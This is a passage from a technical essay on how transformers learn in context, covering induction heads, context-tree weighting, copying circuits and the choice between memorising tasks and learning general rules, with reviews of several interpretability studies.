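| GLA, matching one, two and three tokens | 94.6% | 0.207 |

The heads also improved predictions on real text. Akyürek and colleagues trained models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens of web text and other sources, and replaced two ordinary layers with sets of these heads of the same size. Perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, fell from 16.96 to 15.82 in the transformer, a reduction in loss of about 0.1 bits per token. In GLA, heads of all three lengths together lowered perplexity nearly four times as much as heads that matched a single token alone.

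This is good evidence that matching several tokens helps compress ordinary text. It also suggests that the unmodified transformer had not fully learned to do this, although its architecture allows it. A larger model with more training might gain less from the modification.

### How much of the past to match

Matching more tokens gives a more specific prediction but finds fewer examples. The right number to match can also vary within one text. Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains*, studied sources with this property. In one example with the alphabet a, b and c, the next symbol after b or c depends only on that symbol, but after a it also depends on the symbol before the a. A predictor has to learn from the sequence both how far back to look and what the probabilities are.

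Information theorists solved this problem in the 1990s for data compression, with an algorithm called context-tree weighting. It keeps a count of what followed every context s up to some maximum length D. From these counts it calculates E(s), the probability that an adaptive code like the one for coins would give to all the symbols that followed s. It then works from the longest contexts to the shortest, using

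P(s) = λ × E(s) + (1 − λ) × product of P(qs) over all symbols q

where qs is the context s with one earlier symbol q added, and P(s) = E(s) for the longest contexts. The first term assumes that looking further back than s is useless, and the second assumes that it helps. The number λ is the prior probability that it is useless.

Suppose there are two symbols, D is 1 and λ is 1/2. After an opening a, the sequence runs b a b a b a b a. If the predictor ignores the previous symbol, it sees four of each symbol, which the adaptive coin code encodes with probability 1/630, or 9.3 bits. If it sorts them by the previous symbol, it sees b four times after a, and a four times after b. Each of these runs has a probability of 1/5, so the total is 1/25, or 4.6 bits. The algorithm averages the two probabilities and pays 5.6 bits, less than one bit more than the better option. The explanation with memory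 now has 96% of the weight, and the algorithm gives b a probability of

0.96 × 5/6 + 0.04 × 1/2 ≈ 0.82

The algorithm avoids needlessly long memories even without a prior that favours short ones, because each extra context begins with an uninformed estimate, which uses extra bits until enough symbols have followed that context. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 0.15, so contexts in their sources usually split further.

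Only contexts that match the end of the sequence affect the next prediction, so the result is a weighted average of at most D + 1 estimates. A transformer can compute it in three steps:

1. Attention heads collect what followed earlier occurrences of the last token, the last two tokens, and so on up to D.
2. MLPs use the counts to decide how much weight each length deserves.
3. The network averages the estimates with these weights.

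Zhou and colleagues designed a transformer with D + 2 layers that carries out context-tree weighting exactly, where D is the length of the longest memory. They also trained ordinary transformers on sequences of 1,536 symbols, drawn from sources with a three-symbol alphabet and memories of up to five symbols. One-layer transformers did little better than ignoring the order of the symbols. With two or more layers, the loss followed that of context-tree weighting fairly closely at every position, and the improvement levelled off at four layers, although the exact design would need seven. To explain why fewer layers worked nearly as well, they tried simplified two-layer networks whose MLP received the estimates and some of the counts directly, and found that the MLP could learn nearly the right weights.

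Transformers did considerably worse without MLPs, although earlier studies had found attention layers alone sufficient when the memory has a fixed length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a transformer with two layers and one head per layer can represent the right counting rule for a memory of any fixed length. But networks of that shape did poorly when Zhou and colleagues trained them on variable-length memories. So induction heads can supply the counts, but a good prediction also depends on other parts of the network to select which counts to use.

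Transformers take time to learn even to predict each symbol from the one before it. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), they quickly found a rough solution, stayed near it for a long time and then suddenly approached the optimal loss. They trained much faster on data where the overall frequency of each symbol was uninformative, so an easy rule that partly works can delay learning a better one. In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) found that transformers estimated new chains from context only when the network and training set were large enough, and otherwise memorised the training chains.

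When the current token has never appeared before, there is no earlier match to copy from. Feder and Urbanke tested this case in the experiments comparing transformers with an informed Bayesian predictor. In one kind of source, every context favoured the same tokens, so counts from other contexts could help, and the transformer's prediction after an unseen token was 0.79 bits better than a uniform guess. In sources without a shared preference, the gain was less than 0.0005 bits. The transformer had learned when to rely on other contexts, which a plain matching rule cannot do.

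Another test used sources made of two independent chains and replaced one or both partway through the sequence. The Bayesian predictor assumes that sources never change, so it keeps using tokens from before the switch. When both chains are replaced, the theory predicts 0.345 bits of extra loss, twice as much as when one is replaced, and the transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits. Its errors on a type of source absent from its training data could therefore be predicted from that data. Feder and Urbanke give the same explanation for this match, that attention gathers the counts and MLPs turn them into a forecast.

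### Repetition inside repetition

The networks described so far learned from artificial sequences. Saanum and colleagues tested language models already trained on ordinary text, mainly three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They picked eight random tokens and arranged them in four orders to make four chunks. They then repeated each chunk eight times and shuffled the chunks at random. In a harder version, the chunks came in a few fixed orders, so the sequence repeated at two levels.

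A head that attends equally to everything that followed the current token fails here. If the chunks are abc, bca and cba, for example, a follows c in the second chunk and b follows c in the third. With four orders of eight tokens, a token can have four different successors inside its chunks, and equal attention would often give the correct successor only about a quarter of the weight.

All three models nevertheless learned to predict each sequence accurately as it went on. Saanum and colleagues first identified induction heads with the usual test on repeated random tokens, then checked where these heads attended in the new task. Heads in early layers kept spreading their attention over all the successors. Several heads in later layers shifted their attention to the successor from the right kind of chunk as the sequence went on.

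When the researchers ablated all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so other parts of it must have contributed. Ablating the same number of other heads did little harm.

To find where the later heads get their information about the current chunk, Saanum and colleagues trained probes to tell from each head's output whether the current chunk was of the same type as the previous one. For several heads, the probes were right more than 90% of the time. For the larger groups of chunks, accuracy was lower and the most informative heads were in later layers. The researchers call these informative heads context-matching heads.

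One context-matching head, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, attends to the previous token. After the researchers ablated it, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed the current one, but it could almost never choose those from the right chunk. Saanum and colleagues suggest that such heads work in a chain, each passing information one token further along. The n-gram heads of Akyürek and colleagues similarly depended on two previous-token heads. Another context-matching head attends to several preceding tokens at once.

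In a broader test, they ablated every head whose probe was more than 85% accurate. Both the models' predictions and the induction heads' choices got much worse. Ablating the same number of random heads had a much smaller effect. The same pattern appeared in four other models from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen3 families.

The ablations are stronger evidence than attention patterns alone because they show that the models depend on these heads. The models are also unlikely to have stored the sequences, since the tokens were random, so the procedure is program-like.

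There is less evidence from ordinary language. It consists of 16 short texts, each in two versions, in which the later heads attended more to the correct word. In one text, the writer mentions Stephen Hawking and Stephen King, then reports wanting to read fiction and choosing "Stephen". Matching the preceding tokens is not enough to identify which Stephen is meant, because that depends on information learned in training about which of them wrote novels. Saanum and colleagues say that their circuit may not be enough for tasks that require abstract relations.

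### How far this reaches nested grammars

A machine with a fixed number of states cannot keep track of unlimited nesting. If two kinds of bracket can nest up to ten deep, it needs 2,047 states, one for each possible sequence of open brackets. A context-free grammar needs only three rules, one for each kind of bracket and one for stopping, and these work at any depth. Matching only the most recent tokens also fails to track nesting. In ( [ ] [ ] [ ], each added square pair moves the open round bracket further back but leaves the last few tokens unchanged.

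Nested languages are a good test of the compression hypothesis because the general rule is much shorter than a list of cases. A model that had inferred the three rules from its prompt could correctly close brackets nested more deeply than any in the prompt, but a model that counts what followed similar contexts could not.

None of the experiments in this section includes such a test. Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars are deeply nested, but the networks stored them in their weights. Akyürek and colleagues leave context-free languages to future work. Saanum and colleagues' sequences are hierarchical, but they have only a few levels and a fixed set of chunks, so matching enough of the preceding tokens would solve the task. Hahn and Goyal generated documents from random programs with loops, but the programs all came from the same grammar.

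*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes a transformer that infers both the complexity and the probabilities of the source that generated its prompt, but the sources are Markov chains, which have no nesting. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a network trained only on artificial sequences that inferred some of the structure of real text from its prompt. Real text contains nested phrases, but word frequencies and short matches also lower the loss, so better predictions do not show that the network inferred the nesting.

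## Induction heads as a short program for repetition

Repeating a string is much simpler than tracking nested brackets, and researchers know in detail how a small transformer does it. Given the text "lamp river coin lamp", an induction circuit predicts "river" next. Attention heads find tokens by matching, and "river" does not resemble "lamp", so the circuit needs an earlier head that marks "river" with the token before it.

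### The two heads step by step

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, divides the work into four operations.

1. In the earlier layer, each token attends to the token just before it, using information about position. So "river" attends to the first "lamp".
2. This previous-token head writes a copy of what it finds into an unused part of the vector, which Reddy calls a buffer. The vector at "river" now holds "river" in one part and "lamp" in another.
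3. In the later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, the second "lamp", and compares it with the buffers. Only the buffer at "river" holds "lamp", so most of the attention goes there.
4. The induction head copies "river" from that position into the current vector, and this raises the logit of "river" (the score from which the model calculates a token's probability).

In symbols, let xᵢ be the vector for the token at position i. After the previous-token head has run, position i holds

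hᵢ = xᵢ + W xᵢ₋₁

where W moves the copy into the buffer. The induction head at position t then gives position i the share of attention

share(t, i) = exp(qₜ · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ · kⱼ), with qₜ · kᵢ = b × (xₜ · xᵢ₋₁)

The query qₜ comes from the current token, and the key kᵢ comes from the buffer at position i. If different tokens have orthogonal, unit-length vectors, xₜ · xᵢ₋₁ is 1 when the two tokens are the same and 0 when they differ. The number b is the strength of the match. Without the earlier head, this head would compare xₜ with xᵢ, so the earlier head only contributes a shift of one position. The logit of a token then rises by the output strength c times the total attention on the positions that hold that token.

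With b = 5, the score at "river" is 5 and the other three positions score 0. Since e⁵ is about 148, "river" gets 148/151 of the attention, or 98%. With 1,000 positions, the same b would give it only 13%, and b would have to be about 10 to give it 96%.

If "lamp" had occurred several times, the head would spread its attention equally over the tokens that followed it. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* includes an exact construction of such a head in a two-layer model with one head per layer. The model's vectors are three times as long as the vocabulary. One third of each vector holds the token at that position, one third the token before it, and one third the output. As the match gets stronger, the output approaches the frequencies with which each token has followed the current one.

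A single standard attention layer cannot do this. Before any attention has run, the vector at "river" contains nothing about "lamp", as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, point out. A one-layer head can attend from "lamp" to "river" only if training has taught it that these two tokens go together, which is a stored association again. It can't even store such associations freely. If one head learns to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay". (The one-layer networks that Olsson and colleagues got to form induction heads had a modified form of attention.)

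### Counting the bits

A string of 100 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, costs

100 × log2 50,000 ≈ 1,561 bits

the first time it appears, and no predictor can do better on average. Suppose the string then appears again. A table of all 2.5 billion pairs, fixed during training, is no help with a new random string, so the second copy costs another 1,561 bits. With the copying rule, the first token of the repeat still costs 15.6 bits because nothing announces it. If the rule gives each of the other 99 tokens a probability of 0.99, they cost about 1.4 bits altogether. The second copy then takes 17 bits.

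When the copying rule gives 99% probability to the wrong token, encoding the right one takes at least 6.6 bits. This hardly matters in random strings, where tokens seldom recur by chance, but in prose tokens often recur with different tokens after them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes "copy suppression" heads that reduce such errors, for example by lowering the probability of "love" after "All's fair in love and". A program that copies well in English therefore needs some exceptions, which make it longer than the rule for random strings.

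Compression software has used the same kind of saving since the 1970s. LZ77, the method inside gzip, replaces a repeated string with a pointer giving the distance back and the length to copy. With 32,768 possible distances and 256 possible lengths, the pointer takes 15 + 8 = 23 bits, close to the 17 bits above. The analogy is limited because the LZ77 encoder has access to the text it is about to send and can signal a repeat to the receiver, while an induction head has only the text so far and must infer from one matching token that a repeat may have started.

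In the smallest GPT-2, each attention head has four matrices of 768 × 64 numbers, so the program's two heads have about 393,000 parameters, or 6.3 million bits at 16 bits each. A two-part code that included all of these bits would start to save bits overall after about 4,000 repeated strings of 100 tokens. Training data probably contain far more repetition than that. Godey and Artzi (2026) report in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text, have already appeared within the same 4,000-token context. Many of these must be words such as "the", which a model can predict without copying, so the figure overstates how much copying can save.

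The estimate of 16 bits per parameter is also far too high. Muşat and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer, with one head per layer, to look up labels in its context. Apart from some noise, each layer's weights formed a single diagonal line in a large table. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before. In the second, each token matches a copy of itself, and the output layer predicts the token that the second head retrieved. In a simplified version of the network, three numbers were enough to specify the whole circuit. They correspond to b, c and the strength of the attention to the previous token, which I will call a.

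The circuit is short, but three numbers are enough only because the architecture already provides operations for matching and copying vectors. A network without attention would need a different and perhaps much longer description of the same rule. The program's length therefore partly reflects the architecture, which makes it hard to treat compression and architecture as rival explanations.

### Why the circuit appears suddenly

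Reddy's network read eight labelled items, then had to predict the label of a ninth item from the same class as one of the eight. There were 32 possible labels. In runs designed to encourage in-context learning, accuracy rose slowly and then jumped to almost 100%. During the slow phase, the network learned to pick one of the eight labels in the context at random, which reduces the number of bits needed to encode the correct label from 5 to 3. Attention to previous tokens and attention to the correct label appeared together at the jump.

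To explain the jump, Reddy wrote down the loss of an idealised circuit with N pairs in the context and L possible labels:

loss = ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′))

where

- z = c × (e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N), the lead of the right label over the others in the context
- z′ = c × e^y/(e^y + 2N), its lead over labels that are not in the context
- y = b × e^a/(e^a + N), the strength of the match after both layers.

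At the start, a, b and c are all zero. Increasing a has no effect on the loss while b is zero, and increasing b has no effect while c is zero. But c can grow by itself, because even without matching it helps rule out the 24 labels that are absent from the context. Once c is large enough, increasing b starts to reduce the loss, and then increasing a does too. Each increase makes the others reduce the loss more, so the loss drops sharply, at what Reddy calls a cliff.

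If this explanation is right, c should have no easy way to start when every context contains all the possible labels, because there are no absent labels to rule out. Reddy tested this with eight labels and eight pairs. In a reduced version of the network, only two of six runs learned the circuit, and the other four slowly settled on a worse solution. The full network did not learn it reliably either. Yet copying would have saved 3 bits on every answer, and the rule was just as short as before. This is the best evidence from these small networks that a short rule and a large saving are not enough, and that the optimiser also needs a path on which the early steps bring some benefit.

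An easier rule can also delay the learning of a harder one. In the Markov-chain experiments of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, every sequence came from a new random chain, usually with two or three symbols. The networks first gave all symbols the same probability, then based their predictions on how often each symbol had appeared in the context, and only later on what had followed the current symbol. They learned faster when the overall frequencies were uninformative.

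The order of these stages fits the compression hypothesis. Counting single symbols is a shorter program than counting what follows each symbol. A learner that minimises total description length would start with the shorter program and switch when it had enough data. It would also switch sooner if the shorter program did not compress the data. So the experiment does not distinguish a preference for short programs from an optimiser that simply finds some functions first.

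Two other findings are harder to explain by description length. The first layer receives a useful learning signal only to the extent that the second layer is already close to its correct weights. In networks that represent the distance between tokens, the first layer also temporarily favours looking back an odd number of tokens, although only looking back by one helps compress these sequences. The researchers derived this temporary preference from the training dynamics of a simplified network and then saw it in real transformers.

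### A short rule from symmetric data

Muşat and colleagues mathematically analysed how a simplified network trains. The network has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vectors for items and labels, or about 115,000 weights if D is 64. They prove that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions. In practice, only the three directions that make up an induction head ended up with large values. When the researchers let only those three change, the induction head formed slightly faster.

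The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each training step averages over all possible data, and that the data do not favour any direction for the vectors. Under these assumptions, each training step must affect all items in the same way. The network therefore cannot store a fact about one particular item, and it ends up with a rule that works for any item. This rule is short, as the compression hypothesis predicts, but it results from symmetry, since training includes no penalty on length. Real text lacks this symmetry because some words follow "San" much more often than others, and a model can learn which ones.

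The training objective here was squared error, so the circuit can form without the usual language-modelling loss. This is still consistent with compression, because squared error is also a code length (up to a constant and a scale) if the errors follow a normal distribution.

They also prove, under further assumptions, that the three strengths always appear in the same order. The output appears first, in a time proportional to the number of pairs N, then the match in the second layer, in a time proportional to N², and finally the attention to the previous token. An untrained first layer attends to all earlier positions equally, so each label picks up only a weak trace of its own item. A longer list weakens this trace, so the second layer learns from it more slowly.

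Doubling the length of the list therefore makes the circuit take about four times as long to form. Yet copying saves more bits on longer lists, because guessing among N labels takes log2 N bits. If these savings alone determined the speed of learning, the formation time should not grow like this.

Even the first half of the circuit can need a lot of data. *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* (2024) analyses copying the preceding token, a rule that takes one short sentence to describe, and finds that the number of samples an idealised transformer needs grows with the context length multiplied by the vocabulary size. That product is 51 million for a context of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. A larger vocabulary therefore makes the rule much slower to learn, even though it barely lengthens the rule's description.

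More diverse training data may make a general copying rule the better solution in the end while also making it harder to learn. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) reports that a two-layer network learned such a rule within 20,000 steps only if its training data contained at least about 740 different repeated patterns. With few patterns, it memorised them. A learner that minimised description length would behave the same way, because a list of patterns takes less space to store than a general rule only if the list is short. But *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* cites experiments in which more diverse tokens delayed the formation of parts of the circuit.

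### More heads than the task needs

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments on diversity in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, a study of how the circuit's parts come together. They gave networks two handwritten characters with labels, then one of the characters again, and the networks had to give its label. The labels were random in each sequence. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a while, as the networks guessed between the two labels, then rose to 99.99%. It was also high for characters and pairs of labels that were not in the training data, so the networks had learned a rule.

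Singh and colleagues used "clamping", fixing some of the network's activations throughout training, to find out which parts of the circuit delayed the others. They identified three parts that each develop smoothly, and suggest that their interaction produces the sudden drop in loss. One part copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that this step was easy and concentrated on how the head finds the right token.

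The trained networks had far more heads for copying than they needed. All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some extent, and a network could reach about 98% accuracy with only the strongest of them or with only the other seven. At least three previous-token heads, with overlapping roles, supplied them with information. This redundancy developed without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by randomly disabling parts of a network during training.

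Singh and colleagues trained the same network with only one active head in the second layer, and it still solved the task almost perfectly, though it took longer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training finds the shortest program. The extra heads waste bits in a two-part code, but they can save bits in a prequential code, because the code length is the total loss over training and the network with more heads reaches a low loss sooner. If training favours compression here, it favours compressing the data as the network learns, and the final network can be larger than necessary.

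Chance also affects which circuit forms. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* describes a three-layer network that can form three different induction circuits, all of which solve the same task. Which one develops depends on the network's random initial weights. All three carry out the same rule, so the length of that rule cannot explain why one forms instead of another.

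A transformer can also copy by tracking its position in the earlier string instead of matching tokens. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) compares the two methods. Networks trained on text with little repetition relied on matching tokens, as an induction head does. They did much worse when the test text contained more repeated phrases, where a match no longer identifies a single place to copy from. Moderate repetition in training gave the most reliable copying, and the most repetitive text took longer to learn. So the data influence which copying program a network learns, and a network can compress its training data well with a program that fails on other text.

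### Building the copying in

If induction heads form because text rewards copying, a model with another way to copy should need fewer of them. Godey and Artzi tested something close to this. They added a "Copy-Paste head" at the output of a language model, where it can predict the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the text. The final probability of a token v is

p(v) = (1 − λ) p_LM(v) + λ p_CP(v)

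where p_LM is the ordinary prediction and p_CP(v) is the share of the new head's attention that falls on earlier copies of v. The model calculates λ at each position, so it decides for itself when to copy. The researchers trained it on next-token prediction alone, without marking which tokens it should copy.

They trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, with and without the Copy-Paste head. They counted induction heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter models using the standard test on repeated random tokens. When the test used 128 tokens in total, the models with the Copy-Paste head had 4 induction heads in the rest of the network, and the ordinary models had 13 to 15.

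This supports part of the compression hypothesis. The new component learned to copy through training on the same loss, without special instruction, which suggests that copying lowers the loss whichever part of the network does it. But the number of induction heads also depends heavily on architecture, since adding one component removed most of them. The count is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the attention cut-off used to classify a head as an induction head. The new component must also point to the right position, so it presumably still relies on information about the preceding token from earlier layers.

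The ordinary models were worse at copying than one would expect from the bit count for 100 tokens. When the random sequence and its repeat totalled 2,048 tokens, the standard full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 nats (about 20 bits) per token on the repeat, worse than the 15.6 bits for a uniform guess. The corresponding Copy-Paste model predicted the repeat almost perfectly. Ordinary text rarely repeats a thousand random tokens, so learning to copy accurately over that distance may do little to reduce the training loss.

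Godey and Artzi trace much of the difference to the output layer. It turns a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers into scores for tens of thousands of tokens, and during training the error signal passes back through the same narrow layer. In their 135-million-parameter models, this layer lost more than 99% of the signal's size. The Copy-Paste head chooses among earlier positions instead of the whole vocabulary, and early in a text it preserved up to 85% of the signal's size.

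They tested this explanation with sequences that repeat a single random symbol. The rule is very short, and with 512,000 possible symbols it saves about 19 bits on every token after the first. An ordinary 135-million-parameter model still reached only 34% accuracy, while the version with the Copy-Paste head solved the task at every vocabulary size. The head brought no improvement on text split into single bytes, which needs a vocabulary of only 257 symbols.

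## When training prefers a general rule to memorised answers

Even when copying would save many bits, a network may form the circuit for it slowly or not at all. If the same tasks recur in training, the network can instead store their answers in its weights, and stored answers often predict better than answers worked out from the context. The third claim of the hypothesis is that training finds general procedures as well as stored answers, so the hypothesis needs an account of when training favours one over the other.

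### What storage costs and what a rule costs

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that storing one task takes 100 bits. A general rule that handles every task takes 10,000 bits, but it predicts slightly worse than stored answers do and loses 0.01 bits on every token. For M tasks and N tokens of training data, the two-part code lengths (leaving out the bits that both options share) are

- storage: 100 × M
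- rule: 10,000 + 0.01 × N

Over 1 million tokens, the rule takes 20,000 bits, which is less than storage takes if there are more than 200 tasks. Over 10 million tokens, the rule takes 110,000 bits, which is less than storage only above 1,100 tasks. The rule's advantage therefore grows with the variety of tasks and shrinks with more training on the same ones. With 500 tasks, a learner that always used the shorter code would start with the rule and switch to storage after 4 million tokens.

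The general rule predicts worse because it starts each new context with less information. If each training sequence lists the colours of balls drawn from one of 200 urns, a predictor that has stored all 200 only has to identify the right one, which adds at most 7.6 bits over the whole sequence, as with the coins. A predictor that can handle any urn has to estimate the share of every colour from the draws. This disadvantage shrinks as the number of urns grows, because identifying the right urn takes more draws and almost any possible urn will resemble one of those stored.

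Both of these predictors learn from context in the broad sense. Researchers tell them apart by testing the network on an urn that was not in the training data, which only the general rule can predict well.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran an early and influential test of this kind in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a list of eight numbers, w. The network saw up to 16 examples, each an input x with an output y = w · x plus noise, and predicted the output for each new input. The researchers drew M tasks at random and trained the network only on those.

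For this problem, the best predictor that has stored the M tasks averages them, giving task i a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors of task i on the examples so far) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The best general predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates w from the examples alone:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X contains the inputs so far and y contains the outputs. Memorisation always gives the lowest training loss, but only ridge regression is optimal for new tasks.

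With up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like the storage predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences per task made the networks more like the storage predictor below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, but more like ridge regression above it, even though storage would still have given a lower training loss. Too little exposure to each task can't easily explain this, because even with 32,768 tasks the network saw about 3,900 sequences from each.

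The network did better on new tasks than a storage predictor whose tasks Raventós and colleagues had deliberately blurred, even with the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. This suggests that the network hadn't just stored the training tasks imprecisely. They also found that doubling the length of w from 8 to 16 and then to 32 numbers only roughly doubled the threshold each time. The range of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length, so the network can't have succeeded by training on most of them.

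The first half of this result fits the calculation with 100 bits per task, in which more tasks also favoured the rule. But in that calculation, long enough training favours storage for any fixed number of tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues report that this never happens above the threshold. When they extended the training of a smaller model to 2 million steps, its threshold didn't change.

### A formula for loss and complexity

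Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a balance between how well each strategy predicts and how complicated it is. They treat the network as if it were weighing two hypotheses, memorising and generalising. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (C_mem^β − C_gen^β)

where

- N is the amount of training
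- ΔL is how much lower the loss of the memorising predictor is on the training tasks
- C_mem and C_gen are the description lengths of the two predictors in bits
- α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the network's behaviour.

The formula turns η into a weight w = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the network's prediction should then be

w × (memorising prediction) + (1 − w) × (generalising prediction)

If α were 0 and β were 1, this would match the earlier calculation with storage and rule, apart from the constant γ. With α = 0.5, however, a hundred times more training counts as only ten times more evidence, and with β = 0.5, a description four times as long counts as only twice as complex.

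To estimate the description lengths, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a short Python program, added any data it needs (such as the full table of training tasks), and compressed the result with four standard tools. They used the size of the smallest file as the estimate. Only the memorising predictor's file grows with the number of tasks.

They tested the formula on the urn problem, on linear regression, and on a classification task in which the network had to label a noisy copy of an item from earlier in the sequence. For each version of a task, they trained 11 small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 training tasks and saved them at many points in training. They fitted α, β and γ on 80% of the combinations of task count and training point, then tested the formula on the rest. Across 72 such sets of networks, its predictions closely matched the networks' own. It explained 97%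 of the variation on average in linear regression, and the average agreement in classification was 92%.

The formula also makes predictions about timing. Setting η to zero gives the amount of training at which memorising overtakes generalising:

N* = [ln 2 × (C_mem^β − C_gen^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

The switch time N* should grow faster than the number of tasks, partly because ΔL shrinks as tasks are added. It did on the urn problem, where the researchers had to train for up to 2 million steps to see the switch with 256 urns and up to 10 million with 512. Both switches came later than predicted. If ΔL becomes small enough, N* can be so large that the network keeps generalising throughout any practical training run.

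This offers another explanation of the threshold that Raventós's group found: it could be the point where the switch to memorising takes longer than the experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the earlier claim was wrong because it considered only the distance to ridge regression. In their own networks with 256 and 512 regression tasks, training reduced the distance to both predictors, but the distance to the memorising one fell faster. They expect all these networks to memorise eventually. That is plausible but not settled, since these examples use far fewer tasks than the thresholds Raventós and colleagues reported, which were in the thousands.

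The close fit is good evidence that networks behave as if they traded loss against complexity, but weaker evidence that compression causes this behaviour. The formula assumes a preference for simple predictors rather than deriving it from training. Any process in which memorising takes longer when there is more to memorise would produce a similar pattern, and a formula with three fitted numbers could be flexible enough to match it.

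Some details also fit poorly with description length as the cause. Without β, the formula penalised complexity far more heavily than the networks did. In three versions of the classification task, networks trained on few tasks memorised much more than predicted, and the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalising program by five to get a good fit. Copying a label takes little code but may be hard for a transformer to learn, as Reddy's cliff suggests. At a constant learning rate, many networks stopped partway towards memorising. Gradually lowering the rate fixed this in one regression experiment after 500 warm-up steps but not after 5,000, even though the number of warm-up steps doesn't change a program's length or loss.

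### General rules that fade

A network can switch from a general rule to memorised answers even when the rule already solves the training task. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) reused the handwritten characters from Chan and colleagues' earlier work, in the setting that had most strongly favoured in-context learning. A labelled example of the same class as the character to be labelled always appeared earlier in the sequence, so the network could either copy the label from that example or recall it from its weights.

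The earlier experiments stopped after 500,000 training steps, but Singh and colleagues continued for up to 50 million. The ability to copy new, random labels given to familiar characters rose to a peak and then gradually disappeared, while recall from the weights improved. The training loss kept falling, so it did not reveal the decline. The same thing happened when they replaced the images with word vectors from the LLaMA language models.

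More classes raised the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline. Even when the total was fixed at 256,000 different images, 12,800 classes of 20 images each preserved in-context learning much better than 1,600 classes of 160. Class frequencies that followed Zipf's law delayed both the peak and the decline, but a much steeper skew prevented in-context learning altogether.

A learner that minimises total description length could behave in this way if copying always left a small loss. The researchers suggest that it does, because attention always puts some weight on the wrong positions, but they did not test this. Even a very small loss would be enough. Storing one of 1,600 labels for each of 1,600 classes takes about 17,000 bits, not counting the bits needed to recognise the characters. If copying lost only 0.001 bits per answer, storing the labels would save as many bits as it used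 after about 17 million answers.

Grokking goes in the opposite direction, from stored answers to a rule. The two are compatible if the clock-addition rule predicts the training answers as well as the stored table does, while copying predicts slightly worse than stored labels. A penalty on large weights can then favour the clock-addition rule over the table, while the loss that remains with copying eventually favours storing the labels.

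Singh and colleagues tested such a penalty. A moderate penalty made in-context learning last for as long as they trained, and in some runs the stored answers faded instead. Too strong a penalty brought the decline back. The penalty helped when applied to the MLPs or to the part of the network that processes the images, but not when applied only to the attention layers. Other research has found that MLPs store much of what a model memorises, so the penalty probably worked by discouraging the model from storing answers.

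This supports the idea that copying is the simpler solution, at least if small weights are a fair measure of simplicity. It also counts against the claim that predicting well is enough to favour copying. These networks lost the general rule when they were trained only to lower the prediction loss, but kept it when the researchers added a penalty on the weights, which the prediction loss leaves out.

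### A race between circuits

Neither the formula nor the penalty explains why the general rule appears before memorisation in some runs but not others. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied this question by looking inside two-layer networks. Each training sequence came from one of M Markov chains with ten states, where the next state depends only on the current one.

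All the networks began by predicting from how often each state had appeared so far. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains then learned to recognise the chain and use its memorised probabilities. Those trained on more chains abruptly formed an induction head, which works for any chain.

The recognition circuit is quite different from an induction head. It encodes each pair of neighbouring states, averages the codes over the whole sequence, and passes this average, which the researchers call a task vector, to an MLP that stores the probabilities. When they took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another, the network predicted according to the first chain.

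Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold as a race between the memorising circuit and the induction head. The network's output mixes the predictions of both circuits, and training gives more weight to whichever currently predicts better. The other circuit then has less influence on the output, so it receives a weaker learning signal and falls further behind. An early lead can therefore decide which circuit develops, even if the other would eventually have predicted better. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, so memorising can win only if there are few enough chains to learn quickly.

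Their results at the threshold fit this explanation. They trained 64 networks on 94 chains, changing only the random seed, so the data and the lengths of the possible programs were the same in every run. Some networks formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

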